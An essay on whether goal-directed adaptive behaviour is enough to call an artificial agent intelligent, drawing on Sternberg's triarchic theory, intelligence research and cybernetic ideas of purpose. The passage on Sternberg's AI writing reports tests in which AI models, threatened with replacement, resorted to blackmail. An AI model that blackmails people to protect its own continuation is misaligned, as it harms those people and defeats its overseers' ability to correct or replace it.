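# Whether goal-directed adaptive behaviour is enough to call an artificial agent intelligent

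## What the question asks, and where the definition comes from

The American psychologists Robert Sternberg and William Salter defined intelligence as "goal-directed adaptive behavior" in their chapter on conceptions of intelligence in the *Handbook of Human Intelligence* (1982), which Sternberg edited. The definition described human intelligence in the most general terms. Applying it to a machine takes it outside the field for which they wrote.

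Artificial intelligence researchers have their own versions of the definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, wrote in 1976 of behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to the demands of its environment. David Fogel, a computer scientist, was blunter in 1995, writing that a system "can be said to be intelligent" if it adapts what it does so as to achieve its goals in various environments. Both passages appear in *Definitions of Intelligence*, a list of some seventy definitions that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected while working on their own mathematical measure of intelligence. Fogel's definition both describes intelligent systems and lets us infer from a system's behaviour that it is intelligent.

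The question is whether an artificial agent is intelligent simply because it shows goal-directed adaptive behaviour. "The criterion" here means the claim that it is. In this literature, an agent is a system that receives inputs and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on. The answer depends largely on how strictly "goal-directed", "adaptive" and "behaviour" are defined, and none of these words has a settled meaning.

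### Goals, adaptation and behaviour

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards a particular end state and corrects itself when it strays. A stone rolling downhill also ends up somewhere, but it stops if it hits a fence, whereas a dog heading for its bowl goes round. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what else having a goal requires. One possible requirement is that the goal belong to the system itself. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, observe that a chess program's goal of winning comes from its programmers, not from any desire of its own. That need not disqualify the program. *Intelligence and Creativity*, a 2020 psychology paper, proposes a definition that allows goals to come from the actor or from other people who interact with the actor. It is hard to see how a definition for human beings could exclude goals set by others, since pupils and employees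 use much of their intelligence to pursue them.

"Adaptive" is the most ambiguous of these terms. In a weak sense, behaviour is adaptive if it changes appropriately with circumstances. In a stronger sense, the agent must also learn, so that its behaviour changes as a result of past interactions. Biologists also call a trait adaptive if it improves the odds of survival. The botanist Anthony Trewavas relies on this sense in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (2026), where he defines intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during an individual's lifetime. He concludes that plants are intelligent, since a seedling grows far more root in dry soil and larger leaves in shade. The survival sense doesn't suit most machines, which have no offspring and gain nothing by lasting longer, so an artificial agent's behaviour has to count as changing "appropriately" relative to some goal.

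Psychologists often mean more by "adaptation". Sternberg and Karami (2021), in *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*, distinguish a narrow form, in which people change their behaviour to fit their surroundings, from a broad form, in which they also reshape their surroundings or leave for better ones. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) includes learning, reasoning well, making good decisions and solving problems under adaptation. If adaptation includes all of these, the criterion is almost trivially true, because a machine that reasons well, decides well and solves problems in pursuit of its goals is obviously intelligent. The criterion is worth testing only if someone can establish that behaviour is adaptive without first deciding whether intelligence produced it.

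Finally, the word "behaviour" places intelligence in what an agent does, whereas many psychologists would place it in what a person *can* do. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a maximal capacity to achieve new goals, and cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. A clever person who is asleep or bored has the capacity but shows none of the behaviour. Sternberg himself moved away from "behaviour" within three years. His 1985 definition, quoted in Lancaster University's *Intelligence*, begins with "mental activity" directed towards adapting to, selecting and shaping real-world environments. It is part of his triarchic theory, which explains intelligence by mental components, experience and fit to context. A sceptic about machines could accept this definition and still deny that a given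 program has any mental activity.

### What psychologists have meant by intelligence

Goals and adaptation appear in only some of the definitions of intelligence that psychologists have proposed. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published fourteen experts' views on what intelligence is, and Legg and Hutter quote ten of them. None of the ten uses the word "goal", and only three mention adaptation or adjustment: S. S. Colvin wrote of learning to adjust to one's environment, Rudolf Pintner of adapting to relatively new situations, and L. L. Thurstone of inhibiting and modifying an instinctive adjustment to one's own advantage. Six others named abilities or knowledge. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as abstract thinking, W. F. Dearborn as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, Herbert Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and V. A. C. Henmon as knowledge and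 the capacity for it, while N. E. Haggerty and F. N. Freeman gave lists ranging from sensation or perception to imagination. The tenth, Joseph Peterson, described a biological mechanism that gives many stimuli a unified effect on behaviour.

Later accounts of the symposium differ in emphasis. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, find that learning from experience and adapting to the environment are themes in several of the definitions. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that most of the experts equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. The ten surviving wordings support Urbina and Dillon's description, but they are also compatible with the other account, because a theme can recur without appearing in most of the definitions. Sternberg, who has done the most to present adaptation as common ground, has also built his own theories on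 it.

Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts and received two dozen different definitions, which they published in *What is Intelligence?* (1986). According to Urbina and Dillon, the editors used fifty-five categories to sort the answers. Sternberg and Karami nonetheless count adaptation to the environment as a major point of consensus in 1986 too. These reports are compatible, because experts can disagree about a whole definition and still agree on one part of it. But their agreement that adaptation is part of intelligence doesn't show that it is enough by itself.

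Two other definitions have had wide influence. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became more widely used than Alfred Binet's, described intelligence as a person's global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". Purposeful action corresponds to goal-direction in Sternberg and Salter's definition, and dealing effectively with the environment corresponds to adaptation, but rational thought has no counterpart. A machine that met their definition might therefore fail to meet Wechsler's because it didn't think rationally.

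The other is a statement by 52 professors, which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in an academic journal in 1997 after it had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*. It defines intelligence as a general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, problem solving, abstract thought, a grasp of complex ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. This list does not mention goals or adaptation. Sternberg and Karami argue that the statement describes adaptation in other words, because it also refers to making sense of things and figuring out what to do. Gignac and Szodorai object that such definitions merely give examples of the components of intelligence without a concept that covers them.

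The pattern holds in Legg and Hutter's larger list. Of its thirty-five definitions by psychologists, about a quarter mention adapting or adjusting, and only five mention a goal, end or purpose. Of the eighteen by artificial intelligence researchers, ten mention goals or ends. The list is not a random sample, so these proportions are rough. Still, defining intelligence in terms of goals seems more typical of artificial intelligence researchers than of psychologists.

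Sternberg and Karami offer a way to join the two strands by suggesting that learning, reasoning and judgement all serve one purpose, adaptation. If they are right, adaptation is the purpose of intelligence, but it is also the purpose of many other things, such as fur, an immune system and the habit of sleeping at night. Gignac and Szodorai make much the same point against another definition based on adaptation, warning that the capacity to adapt may be too broad because so many different factors can lead to it.

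### Definitions, criteria and measures

A phrase like Sternberg and Salter's might provide a definition, a criterion or a measure, and part of the difficulty comes from confusing the three. A definition explains what a property is. An observer uses a criterion to decide when to attribute the property to something, and a measure to determine how much of it the thing has. In chemistry, for example, an acid is by definition a substance that gives up hydrogen ions, litmus paper turning red is a criterion for calling a liquid acidic, and pH is a measure of how acidic it is.

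Psychologists have often defined intelligence by how they measure it. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Sternberg and colleagues object that this is circular, because the test designers set out to measure something they already assumed existed. They also object that it blocks progress, because a new test then counts as valid only to the extent that it agrees with the old ones. In the exchange *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), James Flynn, a political scientist known for his work on rising IQ scores, argued that researchers need both a more general concept of intelligence and a measured one, which lets them check whether scores predict success at school or at work.

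The claim being tested is that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is a *sufficient condition* for intelligence, meaning that any agent that shows it is intelligent. Being a square, for example, is sufficient for being a rectangle. A *necessary condition* is one without which the thing cannot occur. Fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run, but a full tank does not guarantee that it will. One clear case of an agent that shows goal-directed adaptive behaviour but is not intelligent would refute sufficiency, whereas an intelligent agent without such behaviour would count only against necessity.

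Psychologists who emphasise adaptation mostly claim that it is necessary for intelligence. Sternberg and Karami call it the *sine qua non* of intelligence, biologically speaking, but add that there is more to intelligence than adaptation to the environment. Whatever long-standing agreement there is about adaptation therefore gives little direct support to the claim that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is sufficient. The difference between necessary and sufficient did no harm within human psychology, because everyone to whom Sternberg and Salter's phrase applied could already talk, remember, plan and reason, and nobody was proposing to apply it to anything else.

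A defender of the criterion can answer counterexamples with an idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap described a procedure he called explication, in which a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to serve in most of the cases where people used it. It must also be exact, fruitful (meaning that it helps scientists state general laws), and as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, which is further from ordinary usage but let zoologists say much more about the animals it covers. Carnap wrote that it "makes no good sense" to ask whether such a replacement is right or wrong, and that one should ask whether it is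 satisfactory, and more so than its rivals. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the procedure to intelligence in people and machines.

If the criterion reports what people already mean by "intelligent", a single machine that meets it but plainly lacks intelligence refutes it. If the criterion is an explication, meaning a proposal for a better concept, its defender may accept the odd result, as zoologists accepted that a whale is not a fish, and point to what the new concept explains. But Chen notes that nobody would accept a definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, however exact and simple, because it has too little connection to the original idea. Someone who calls a great many simple devices intelligent should therefore explain what science gains by doing so.

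The best-established findings about human intelligence address a different question, so they cannot settle this one. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed the pattern to a single *general factor*, or *g*. Sternberg and colleagues illustrate the statistics with five tests: vocabulary, general information, reading comprehension, computation and mathematical problem solving. The researcher computes the correlation between every pair of tests, on a scale from –1 to 1, then uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying factors that would explain the correlations. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is *a* × *g* + *s*, where *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, *a* is how strongly the test draws on that factor, and *s* is everything specific to the test, including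 chance.

A person's *g* score gives their position relative to other people, so zero on the usual scale means average ability, not a lack of it. If everybody had the same abilities, the correlations between test scores would vanish, and *g* with them, but nobody would be less intelligent. Finding a general factor also does not show that the things tested are intelligent. An engineer who scored a hundred cars for acceleration, top speed and hill climbing would probably find one too. According to Gignac and Szodorai, the purpose of psychological tests is to compare people's performance. The researcher decides beforehand which kinds of system to compare. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, doubts that *g* captures intelligence as adaptation even in humans.

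Intelligence concerns what a system can do and how it does it. Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question, and answering one does not answer the other. Trewavas, for instance, attributes purpose to plants but adds that purpose in this biological sense does not imply conscious control.

### Three readings of the criterion

The strength of the criterion depends on what a speaker means by its words. Consider a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charging dock when its battery runs low. It goes round a chair placed in its way, and if someone carries it into the next room, it sets off again from there. On the *minimal reading*, the criterion requires only behaviour that corrects itself towards an end state, so the vacuum cleaner is intelligent, if only slightly.

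The *learning reading* also requires that past interactions improve later behaviour. Some robot vacuum cleaners meet this requirement because they map the home over their first few runs, then cover the same floor in less time and avoid a rug whose fringe once jammed the brushes. A cheaper model that wanders until its battery runs low and then follows a signal back to the dock satisfies only the minimal reading, although an observer might have trouble telling the two machines apart on any single afternoon.

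On the *broad reading*, the agent must also achieve many goals in varied and new circumstances. Even the expensive model fails this test, because it can do only one job in one kind of place. It cannot look for a lost earring or carry a cup to the kitchen, and it is useless on a lawn.

Each stronger reading admits fewer machines, which makes counterexamples harder to find, but it is also less exact. Self-correction is fairly easy to check, whereas the broad reading needs someone to decide how many goals are "many" and how new is "new". Chen warns that a definition relying on words like "broad" or "complex" is open to arbitrary interpretation. The stronger readings also add to the original phrase, which mentions neither learning nor breadth. Sternberg and Salter could leave both out because every healthy person can learn and turn to a new task. With a machine, each ability has to be established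 separately. A defender who moves to a stronger reading to exclude a simple device has given up the earlier claim and is defending a different one.

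## Sternberg's triarchic theory

In *Beyond IQ* (1985), Sternberg defines intelligence as "mental activity" directed towards purposive adaptation to, and selection and shaping of, real-world environments "relevant to one's life". This definition keeps adaptation from his phrase with Salter, replaces "goal-directed" with "purposive", and adds the other elements. Each addition affects which agents would qualify as intelligent.

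The phrase "mental activity" locates intelligence in what goes on in an agent's mind rather than in what it does. A woman working out how to leave a failing firm is using her intelligence before anyone could observe a result. A blink protects the eye from dust, but on this definition it shows no intelligence because it is a reflex.

Sternberg also includes shaping and selection as ways of dealing with an environment. Someone who can't concentrate in a noisy office might learn to ignore the noise (adaptation in the narrow sense), persuade her colleagues to keep the mornings quiet (shaping), or find another job (selection). The robot vacuum cleaner that steers round a chair only adapts, because it cannot choose a different house to clean or get its owner to clear the floor.

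The phrase "relevant to one's life" limits the environments in which performance counts. Sternberg has long objected to judging people by puzzles that most of them never meet outside conventional intelligence tests. In his later research among the Yup'ik of Alaska, for example, he reports that children could drive a dog sled across scores of miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey that would have killed most of their teachers.

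Sternberg's condition that an environment be relevant to one's life is hard to apply to a machine. If a chess program's "life" consists of whatever people use it for, chess is relevant to its life and the condition excludes nothing. If having a life takes more than that, the condition may exclude every machine, however well it performs. Sternberg was writing about people, so he did not need to choose between these readings.

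Sternberg had set out the theory behind the definition a year earlier, in *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984). The theory is called triarchic because it has three parts. The componential subtheory describes the mental processes that produce intelligent behaviour. The experiential subtheory relates those processes to how familiar a task is, and the contextual subtheory relates them to the world the person lives in.

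### One analogy, step by step

Consider the problem "bird is to nest as bee is to …", with four possible answers: honey, hive, wing and flower. Sternberg (2005), in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, divides the solution of such a problem into seven components:

- *Encoding*: the solver registers each word and recalls what it stands for.
- *Inference*: the solver works out the relation between bird and nest (a bird lives in a nest).
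- *Mapping*: the solver connects bird with bee, since both are flying animals that have homes.
- *Application*: the solver carries the relation over to the bee, and now needs a word for the place where a bee lives.
- *Comparison*: the solver checks the four answers against that idea.
- *Justification*: the solver settles on "hive" as the best of the four, even if it isn't a perfect match. (A bird builds its own nest, whereas a beekeeper often supplies the hive.)
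- *Preparation-response*: the solver gets ready for the problem and gives the answer.

Sternberg could not observe these steps, so he inferred them from how long people took. In a simple model of this kind, the time *T* that a person needs for a problem is

*T* = *k* + *n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + …

Here each *t* is the time one component takes to run once, each *n* is the number of times the problem requires it, and *k* is a constant, the part of the time that does not vary with the problem. A researcher who varies the problems can estimate every *t* and then see which components correlate with scores on reasoning tests. Sternberg was puzzled at first to find that preparation-response, the component he had estimated from *k*, usually correlated most highly with reasoning scores.

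This result led him to propose higher-order processes, which he called *metacomponents*, that plan, monitor and evaluate the work. In the bee problem, they include recognising that the task is an analogy, deciding to look for a relation rather than just a word that goes with "bee", and checking the answer. The processes that carry out the plan, such as inference and comparison, are *performance components*.

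Several of Sternberg's findings fit this division of labour. Good reasoners spent relatively more time than poor ones planning the whole problem before they started. As children grew older, the time they spent on encoding fell and then rose, apparently because they had discovered that careful encoding saves time later. Younger children relied more on word association, which might well lead them to choose "honey", while older children relied more on abstract relations.

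*Knowledge-acquisition components* are the processes people use to learn what they need in the first place. A child who has never met the word "hive" might work out its meaning from a story in which bees fly back to one every evening. She has to pick out the relevant details (selective encoding), relate them to what she already knows about homes (selective comparison) and put the clues together (selective combination). Sternberg tested whether people can learn to do this better. He divided 81 participants into five groups. Three received different kinds of instruction in working out unfamiliar words, one only practised, and one did nothing. The three instructed groups did better afterwards than the other two, and practice alone brought no advantage.

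The componential subtheory poses a problem for judging intelligence by behaviour alone. To complete an analogy, one child might choose "hive" because she has often heard it with "bee", while her sister infers the relation. Both give the same answer, but only the sister has reasoned by analogy.

### From three subtheories to three abilities

In the experiential subtheory, a task reveals most about a person's intelligence when it is fairly new to them or when they are learning to do it automatically. A learner driver has to think about the clutch and the mirrors. A year later she changes gear without thinking about it and can give her attention to finding her way through an unfamiliar town. According to the 1984 article, automatic processing frees mental resources for whatever is new, and people who cope well with a new task can start to automate it sooner.

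To measure the ability to deal with novelty, Sternberg and a colleague gave 80 people problems about invented concepts. For example, an object was "grue" if it was green until the year 2000 and blue thereafter. Participants had to predict later states from incomplete information about earlier ones. How they handled the switch from ordinary colour concepts to the invented ones and back was a particularly good measure of the ability. In other studies, 60 people solved ordinary analogies and series after reading a premise they had to treat as true, even when it was absurd, such as "dancers eat shoes".

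If Sternberg is right about novelty, whether a performance demonstrates intelligence depends partly on the performer's past. The bee problem tests reasoning in someone who has never seen it, but someone who has learned the answer can solve it from memory. An observer who doesn't know the person's history cannot tell whether they reasoned or remembered.

The contextual subtheory describes what the mental processes are for. According to the 1984 article, people normally adapt to their environment. When it doesn't suit their values, aptitudes or interests, they may try to shape it, and if that fails, they may look for another. Sternberg holds that the mental processes are the same in every culture, since people everywhere have to define problems and find ways to solve them. But the solutions that count as intelligent differ from place to place.

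By the late 1990s Sternberg had recast the theory as one of "successful intelligence", which emphasises three abilities. All three use the same components, but on different kinds of problem. People use *analytical* intelligence when they apply the components to fairly familiar and abstract problems, such as the bee analogy, *creative* intelligence when they apply them to relatively novel tasks, and *practical* intelligence when they apply them to everyday situations in which they need to adapt to, shape or select an environment. The abilities do not match the subtheories exactly. The components underlie all three, not just the analytical one, and automatisation, which was half of the experiential subtheory, has no clear successor.

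Sternberg also later gave goals a larger role, defining successful intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's sociocultural context, by making the most of one's strengths and correcting or compensating for one's weaknesses. This included choosing worthwhile goals and fitting them into a coherent whole. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) makes this explicit by starting the definition with the ability to "formulate" goals, as well as to strive for and achieve them. A machine that pursues only the goals people give it would not fully meet this definition, even if it achieved all of them.

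### Whether adaptive behaviour is sufficient in the theory

By itself, the contextual subtheory comes close to the criterion. In the 1984 article, it defines "intelligent behavior" as purposively adapting to, shaping and selecting relevant environments. It does not mention what produces the behaviour, so anything that behaved this way would apparently behave intelligently.

Requiring an agent to shape or select its environment excludes few simple cases if an observer judges this by behaviour. A beaver shapes its environment when it dams a stream, and a stork selects a better one when it flies to Africa for the winter. Termites shape theirs by building ventilated mounds many times their own height. Some people would credit a beaver with a little intelligence, but few would consider a termite more intelligent than a dog because it changes its surroundings more.

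According to the article, the experiential subtheory "further constrains" the contextual definition by treating contextually intelligent behaviour as most relevant to demonstrating intelligence when it involves novelty, automatisation or both. This wording suggests that adaptive behaviour can demonstrate intelligence to different degrees. An adult who ties her shoelaces is behaving adaptively, but she demonstrates very little intelligence by it. The componential subtheory identifies the mental mechanisms by which people learn, plan, carry out and evaluate such behaviour. TECFA's *Triarchic Theory (R. Sternberg)*, a summary from an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva, similarly describes the componential subtheory as covering how a person generates behaviour and the contextual subtheory as covering which behaviour is intelligent and where. A complete explanation of intelligence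 needs all three subtheories.

There are two ways to understand the mental mechanisms in Sternberg's theory. They might only explain how humans manage to behave intelligently, in which case a machine might do so by other means, just as an aeroplane flies without a bird's feathers. Or they might be part of what makes behaviour intelligent, just as a banknote's origin is part of what makes it money, which is why even a perfect copy is a forgery.

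Sternberg's 1984 wording leaves open whether goal-directed adaptive behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. Under his 1985 definition it is not sufficient, because that definition identifies intelligence with mental activity, so the behaviour must also be produced by mental activity.

A machine might still qualify. Sternberg describes metacomponents by what they do, such as recognising a problem, choosing a strategy and monitoring progress, and nothing in these descriptions requires a brain. He and his colleagues represent people's practical know-how as sets of "if-then" rules, a format also used in computer programs. The theory does not settle whether a program that carried out all these functions would have any mental activity, because Sternberg developed it for people, whose mental activity was not in doubt.

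### Evidence from tests, colleges and jobs

Sternberg designed the Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test to check whether the three abilities are distinct. Each ability is tested by three multiple-choice parts, with verbal, numerical and pictorial material, and one essay, making twelve parts in all. The analytical tasks include continuing a series of numbers, and the practical ones include planning a route through an amusement park. In one creative task, students solve analogies on the assumption that money falls off trees. The essays cover the use of security guards in schools (analytical), the ideal school (creative) and a problem in the student's own life (practical).

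Sternberg and his colleagues gave the test to 326 high-school students and found separate analytical, creative and practical factors that did not correlate with one another. This counts against a single general factor, but two features of the study weaken the evidence. First, the multiple-choice parts tended to correlate substantially with each other, and Sternberg attributes the independence of the factors to the essays. The creative and practical factors each depended most heavily on a single essay. Second, the schools had identified these students as gifted. General ability varies less in such a group, so correlations between tests tend to be smaller.

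A larger study used only the multiple-choice parts, with 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. It compared five statistical models. A model with analytical, creative and practical factors fitted best, and one with a general factor fitted relatively poorly. This time, however, the best-fitting model allowed the three factors to correlate, so something more general could still lie behind them.

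Elena Grigorenko and Sternberg gave entirely different tests to 511 schoolchildren in Russia, 490 of their mothers and 328 of their fathers, and again found three factors. Among the adults, practical intelligence best predicted physical and mental health, followed by analytical and then creative intelligence. But the practical measure relied partly on people's own reports of their skills, and the health measures also relied on self-report. People who describe themselves favourably on one questionnaire may do so on another, whatever their practical intelligence.

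The Rainbow Project tested whether the theory could improve the prediction of college grades. At thirteen colleges and two high schools, 1,015 students took the multiple-choice part of the triarchic test and six further tests, which included writing captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, telling stories from pictures and judging how to respond to awkward situations in short films. Sternberg reports that these tests "significantly and substantially" improved on the SAT, the standard American college admissions test, in predicting first-year grades, though his 2005 review gives no figure for the improvement. He also reports that using them for admissions would produce a more ethnically diverse class. The project provides good reason to think that the SAT misses something useful, but less reason to think that it misses exactly two further abilities, since a varied set of extra tests could improve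 prediction by measuring something else, such as motivation or fluency in writing.

Studies of *tacit knowledge* bear more directly on adaptation. Sternberg and his colleagues use the term for knowledge that people need to do well in a particular setting, but that nobody explicitly teaches and people often don't put into words. In one test for sales staff, participants rate several ways of selling a cheap photocopier that has been piling up unsold. The researchers have measured tacit knowledge in more than two dozen occupations.

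Scores on the tacit-knowledge tests for managers and for academics correlated at about 0.5, but tacit-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on conventional intelligence tests. They predicted performance at work at least as well as conventional tests did. In research on military leadership with 562 participants, a tacit-knowledge test for military leaders predicted ratings of their effectiveness, whereas a conventional intelligence test and the tacit-knowledge test for managers did not. Long experience in a job did not guarantee a high score, because some people had learned little from it.

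Researchers tested 85 children near Kisumu in Kenya on how well they could identify local herbal medicines and say where they came from, what they were for and how much to take. Children in these villages used such knowledge to treat themselves or others about once a week. Their scores did not correlate with scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning, and they correlated negatively with scores on tests of vocabulary and other formal knowledge. The anthropologists on the team had observed that many families placed little value on Western schooling, which would be of little use in farming. Sternberg therefore suggests that some children put their effort into local knowledge and others into school.

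The Kenyan findings show that children can adapt well to one environment without doing well on conventional tests. They cannot show which of the two is the better guide to intelligence, because a child may know many medicines through a good memory, careful teaching from a grandmother, or both.

### The critics of 2003

Two psychologists published detailed objections to this research in the journal *Intelligence* in 2003. One of them, Nathan Brody, reanalysed data from the Triarchic Abilities Test. He argued that its three scores were not independent of each other or of the general factor, *g*, and that *g* explained much of their power to predict academic achievement.

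Gottfredson concentrated on practical intelligence, which she argued is a set of specific skills that people learn to cope with a specific environment, rather than a broad ability. She also thought it absurd to claim that conventional tests fail to measure practical intelligence. Scores on these tests are related to practical outcomes. They correlate moderately with income, especially in middle age, and more strongly with occupational prestige, and they help to predict who stays out of jail and who stays alive.

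Sternberg replied to both critics in the same journal, and he answers their main points in his 2005 review. He argues that multiple-choice tests correlate much more with each other than with essays, so researchers should also use other formats to measure creative and practical abilities. He accepts that tacit-knowledge tests may have a general factor of their own, but because it differs from the one in academic tests, he suggests that neither is truly general.

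Sternberg answers the charge that he is measuring specific knowledge by denying that there is a clear line between intelligence and expertise. He argues that all intelligence tests measure "developing expertise", and supports this with a study of 358 schoolchildren in Tanzania who took reasoning tests twice. In the control group, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.8. Other children received five to ten minutes of instruction on each test between the two sittings, and their scores correlated at about 0.3. Their second scores also predicted their performance on other cognitive tasks better than their first scores did.

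This is good evidence that a single score can seriously misrepresent children who have little experience of such tests, but it is less convincing as a reply to Gottfredson. If brief instruction reveals which children learn quickly, the second score may have predicted better because it was a better measure of a general ability to learn.

Neither position supports the criterion much. If Gottfredson is right, success in one setting may reflect only knowledge of that setting, so a machine that succeeded there would have shown a skill, not intelligence. If Sternberg is right, practical success can indicate intelligence, but only when the person has learned from experience. A program whose programmer had typed in good answers to the photocopier problem would score well without having learned anything.

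### Adaptive intelligence

Since 2019 Sternberg has tied intelligence more closely to survival. In his theory of *adaptive intelligence*, he judges thought and behaviour by whether they help humanity and other species to last. His example in *Adaptive Intelligence* is the tragedy of the commons, in which farmers share a pasture. Each farmer is clever to let his cattle eat more than their share, since he gains by it, but when all the farmers do this the grass runs out and many of the cattle starve.

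Sternberg thinks humanity is behaving in much the same way. Average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet air pollution kills some 4.2 million people a year, and doctors and patients overuse antibiotics until they stop working. Adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes survive, so wrecking the planet is unintelligent whatever the motive. Sternberg concedes that if "intelligence" means general intelligence, it may be largely correct to blame these problems on greed and short-sightedness rather than a lack of intelligence.

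That reply is only as useful as the definition it relies on. The definition draws attention to a kind of failure that IQ tests ignore, but it also makes an agent's intelligence depend on consequences that may be far outside the agent's control. Suppose an oil company and a conservation agency run identical copies of a computer model, one to find new oilfields and the other to protect a forest. One copy might count as adaptively intelligent and the other not, even though both work in the same way.

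Sternberg had earlier tried a less drastic solution, adding wisdom to analytical, creative and practical ability. He came to think it only partly successful, because someone who designed, perfected and delivered a weapon that could destroy civilisation would be extremely unwise but could still score highly overall. However, he has not always treated destructive behaviour as unintelligent. According to Progress Focused's *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible*, which summarises an article he published in 2024, he wrote that dictators use intelligence for destructive purposes. In the same article, he located intelligence in the interaction between a person, a task and a situation, not in the person alone.

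Sternberg, the psychologist who did most to popularise the definition of intelligence as adaptation, does not think survival is enough for intelligence. He points out that cockroaches have been highly adaptive as a species, having existed for roughly 300 million years, but nobody would rank them among the more intelligent animals. He explains this by their limited ability to shape and select their environments. Whether or not that explanation is right, cockroaches are a counterexample to the simplest form of the definition.

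### What Sternberg has written about AI

Sternberg's writing on AI is mainly about its effects on human intelligence. In 2024 he warned that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose skills through disuse, settle for mediocre creative work and lose track of which ideas are their own. Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, develop these concerns, but they also say that AI can perform complex intellectual and creative tasks and improves as it learns from data. They describe human intelligence as the capacity to adapt to changing environments, so AI would seem to have at least some of that capacity.

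They do see limits, and write that finding problems is still a human attribute and that AI is better at generating ideas than at evaluating them. In the triarchic theory, this would mean that AI is weak in two metacomponents, recognising that a problem exists and evaluating the solution. That would be the right kind of reason to doubt a machine's intelligence on Sternberg's theory, because it concerns how the machine works. But the evidence is thin, and for the claim about evaluation they rely heavily on an argument that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden published in 1998, more than two decades before the systems they discuss.

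Sternberg went further in AI's favour in *Does AI increase cognitive abilities, decrease them, or a little bit of each?* (January 2026). He argued that generative AI differs from pens and calculators because it does some of the "higher-level cognitive work" itself, and that its original products may surpass those of gifted people. He wrote that AI is well on the way to leaving people "in the dust" on IQ tests. He also listed the kinds of thinking in which computers specialise: breaking a problem down, finding patterns, picking out the most important details and constructing a solution step by step. This list overlaps a good deal with the componential subtheory, in which people define problems, choose strategies and select relevant information.

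The same essay describes the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His replies make Chinese speakers outside think he understands the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a program likewise follows rules without understanding anything. Sternberg uses the story mainly to warn that people who rely on AI may become like the man in the room and mistake the AI's work for their own. Searle's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does higher-level cognitive work, unless such work requires no understanding.

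Sternberg mainly reserves wisdom for human beings, together with the practical intelligence to act on it and the kind of creativity that makes the world better. He argues that IQ has not solved any of the world's great problems and that AI won't either. He also writes that AI does not care about its users and only fulfils the mission of its programmers.

His own evidence complicates that last claim. He cites tests from 2025 in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave AI systems a simulated job and then threatened to interfere with the job or replace them. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, which their programmers had not intended. The models pursued a goal and changed their behaviour when something got in the way, so they met at least the minimal reading of the criterion. By the standard of adaptive intelligence, such blackmail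 would count against them if it harmed people's chances of survival, however well it worked.

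## Thermostats, Ashby's homeostat and slime moulds

The best-known objection to the criterion is that a thermostat meets it. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes and turns the heating on when the room cools to 66, then opens and turns the heating off when the room reaches 70. If someone opens a window in January, the room cools to 66 sooner and the heating runs for more of the day. The thermostat responds in the same way to a draught, a cold night or a broken pane, because it registers only temperature.

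Between 66 and 70 degrees the switch stays as it was, so at 68 the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last at 66 or at 70. The thermostat's behaviour therefore depends slightly on its past, but its rule never changes, so it doesn't improve. It meets the minimal reading of the criterion, which requires only self-correction towards an end state, but fails the learning and broad readings.

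Someone who holds that goal-directed adaptive behaviour is enough for intelligence can either accept that thermostats are very slightly intelligent or deny that they have goals. The denial is harder to defend than it looks, because the well-known account of purpose in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) implies that thermostats do have goals.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a goal. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned this idea into a general classification of behaviour in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*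 (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A goal in this sense need not be a thought, so a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has one.

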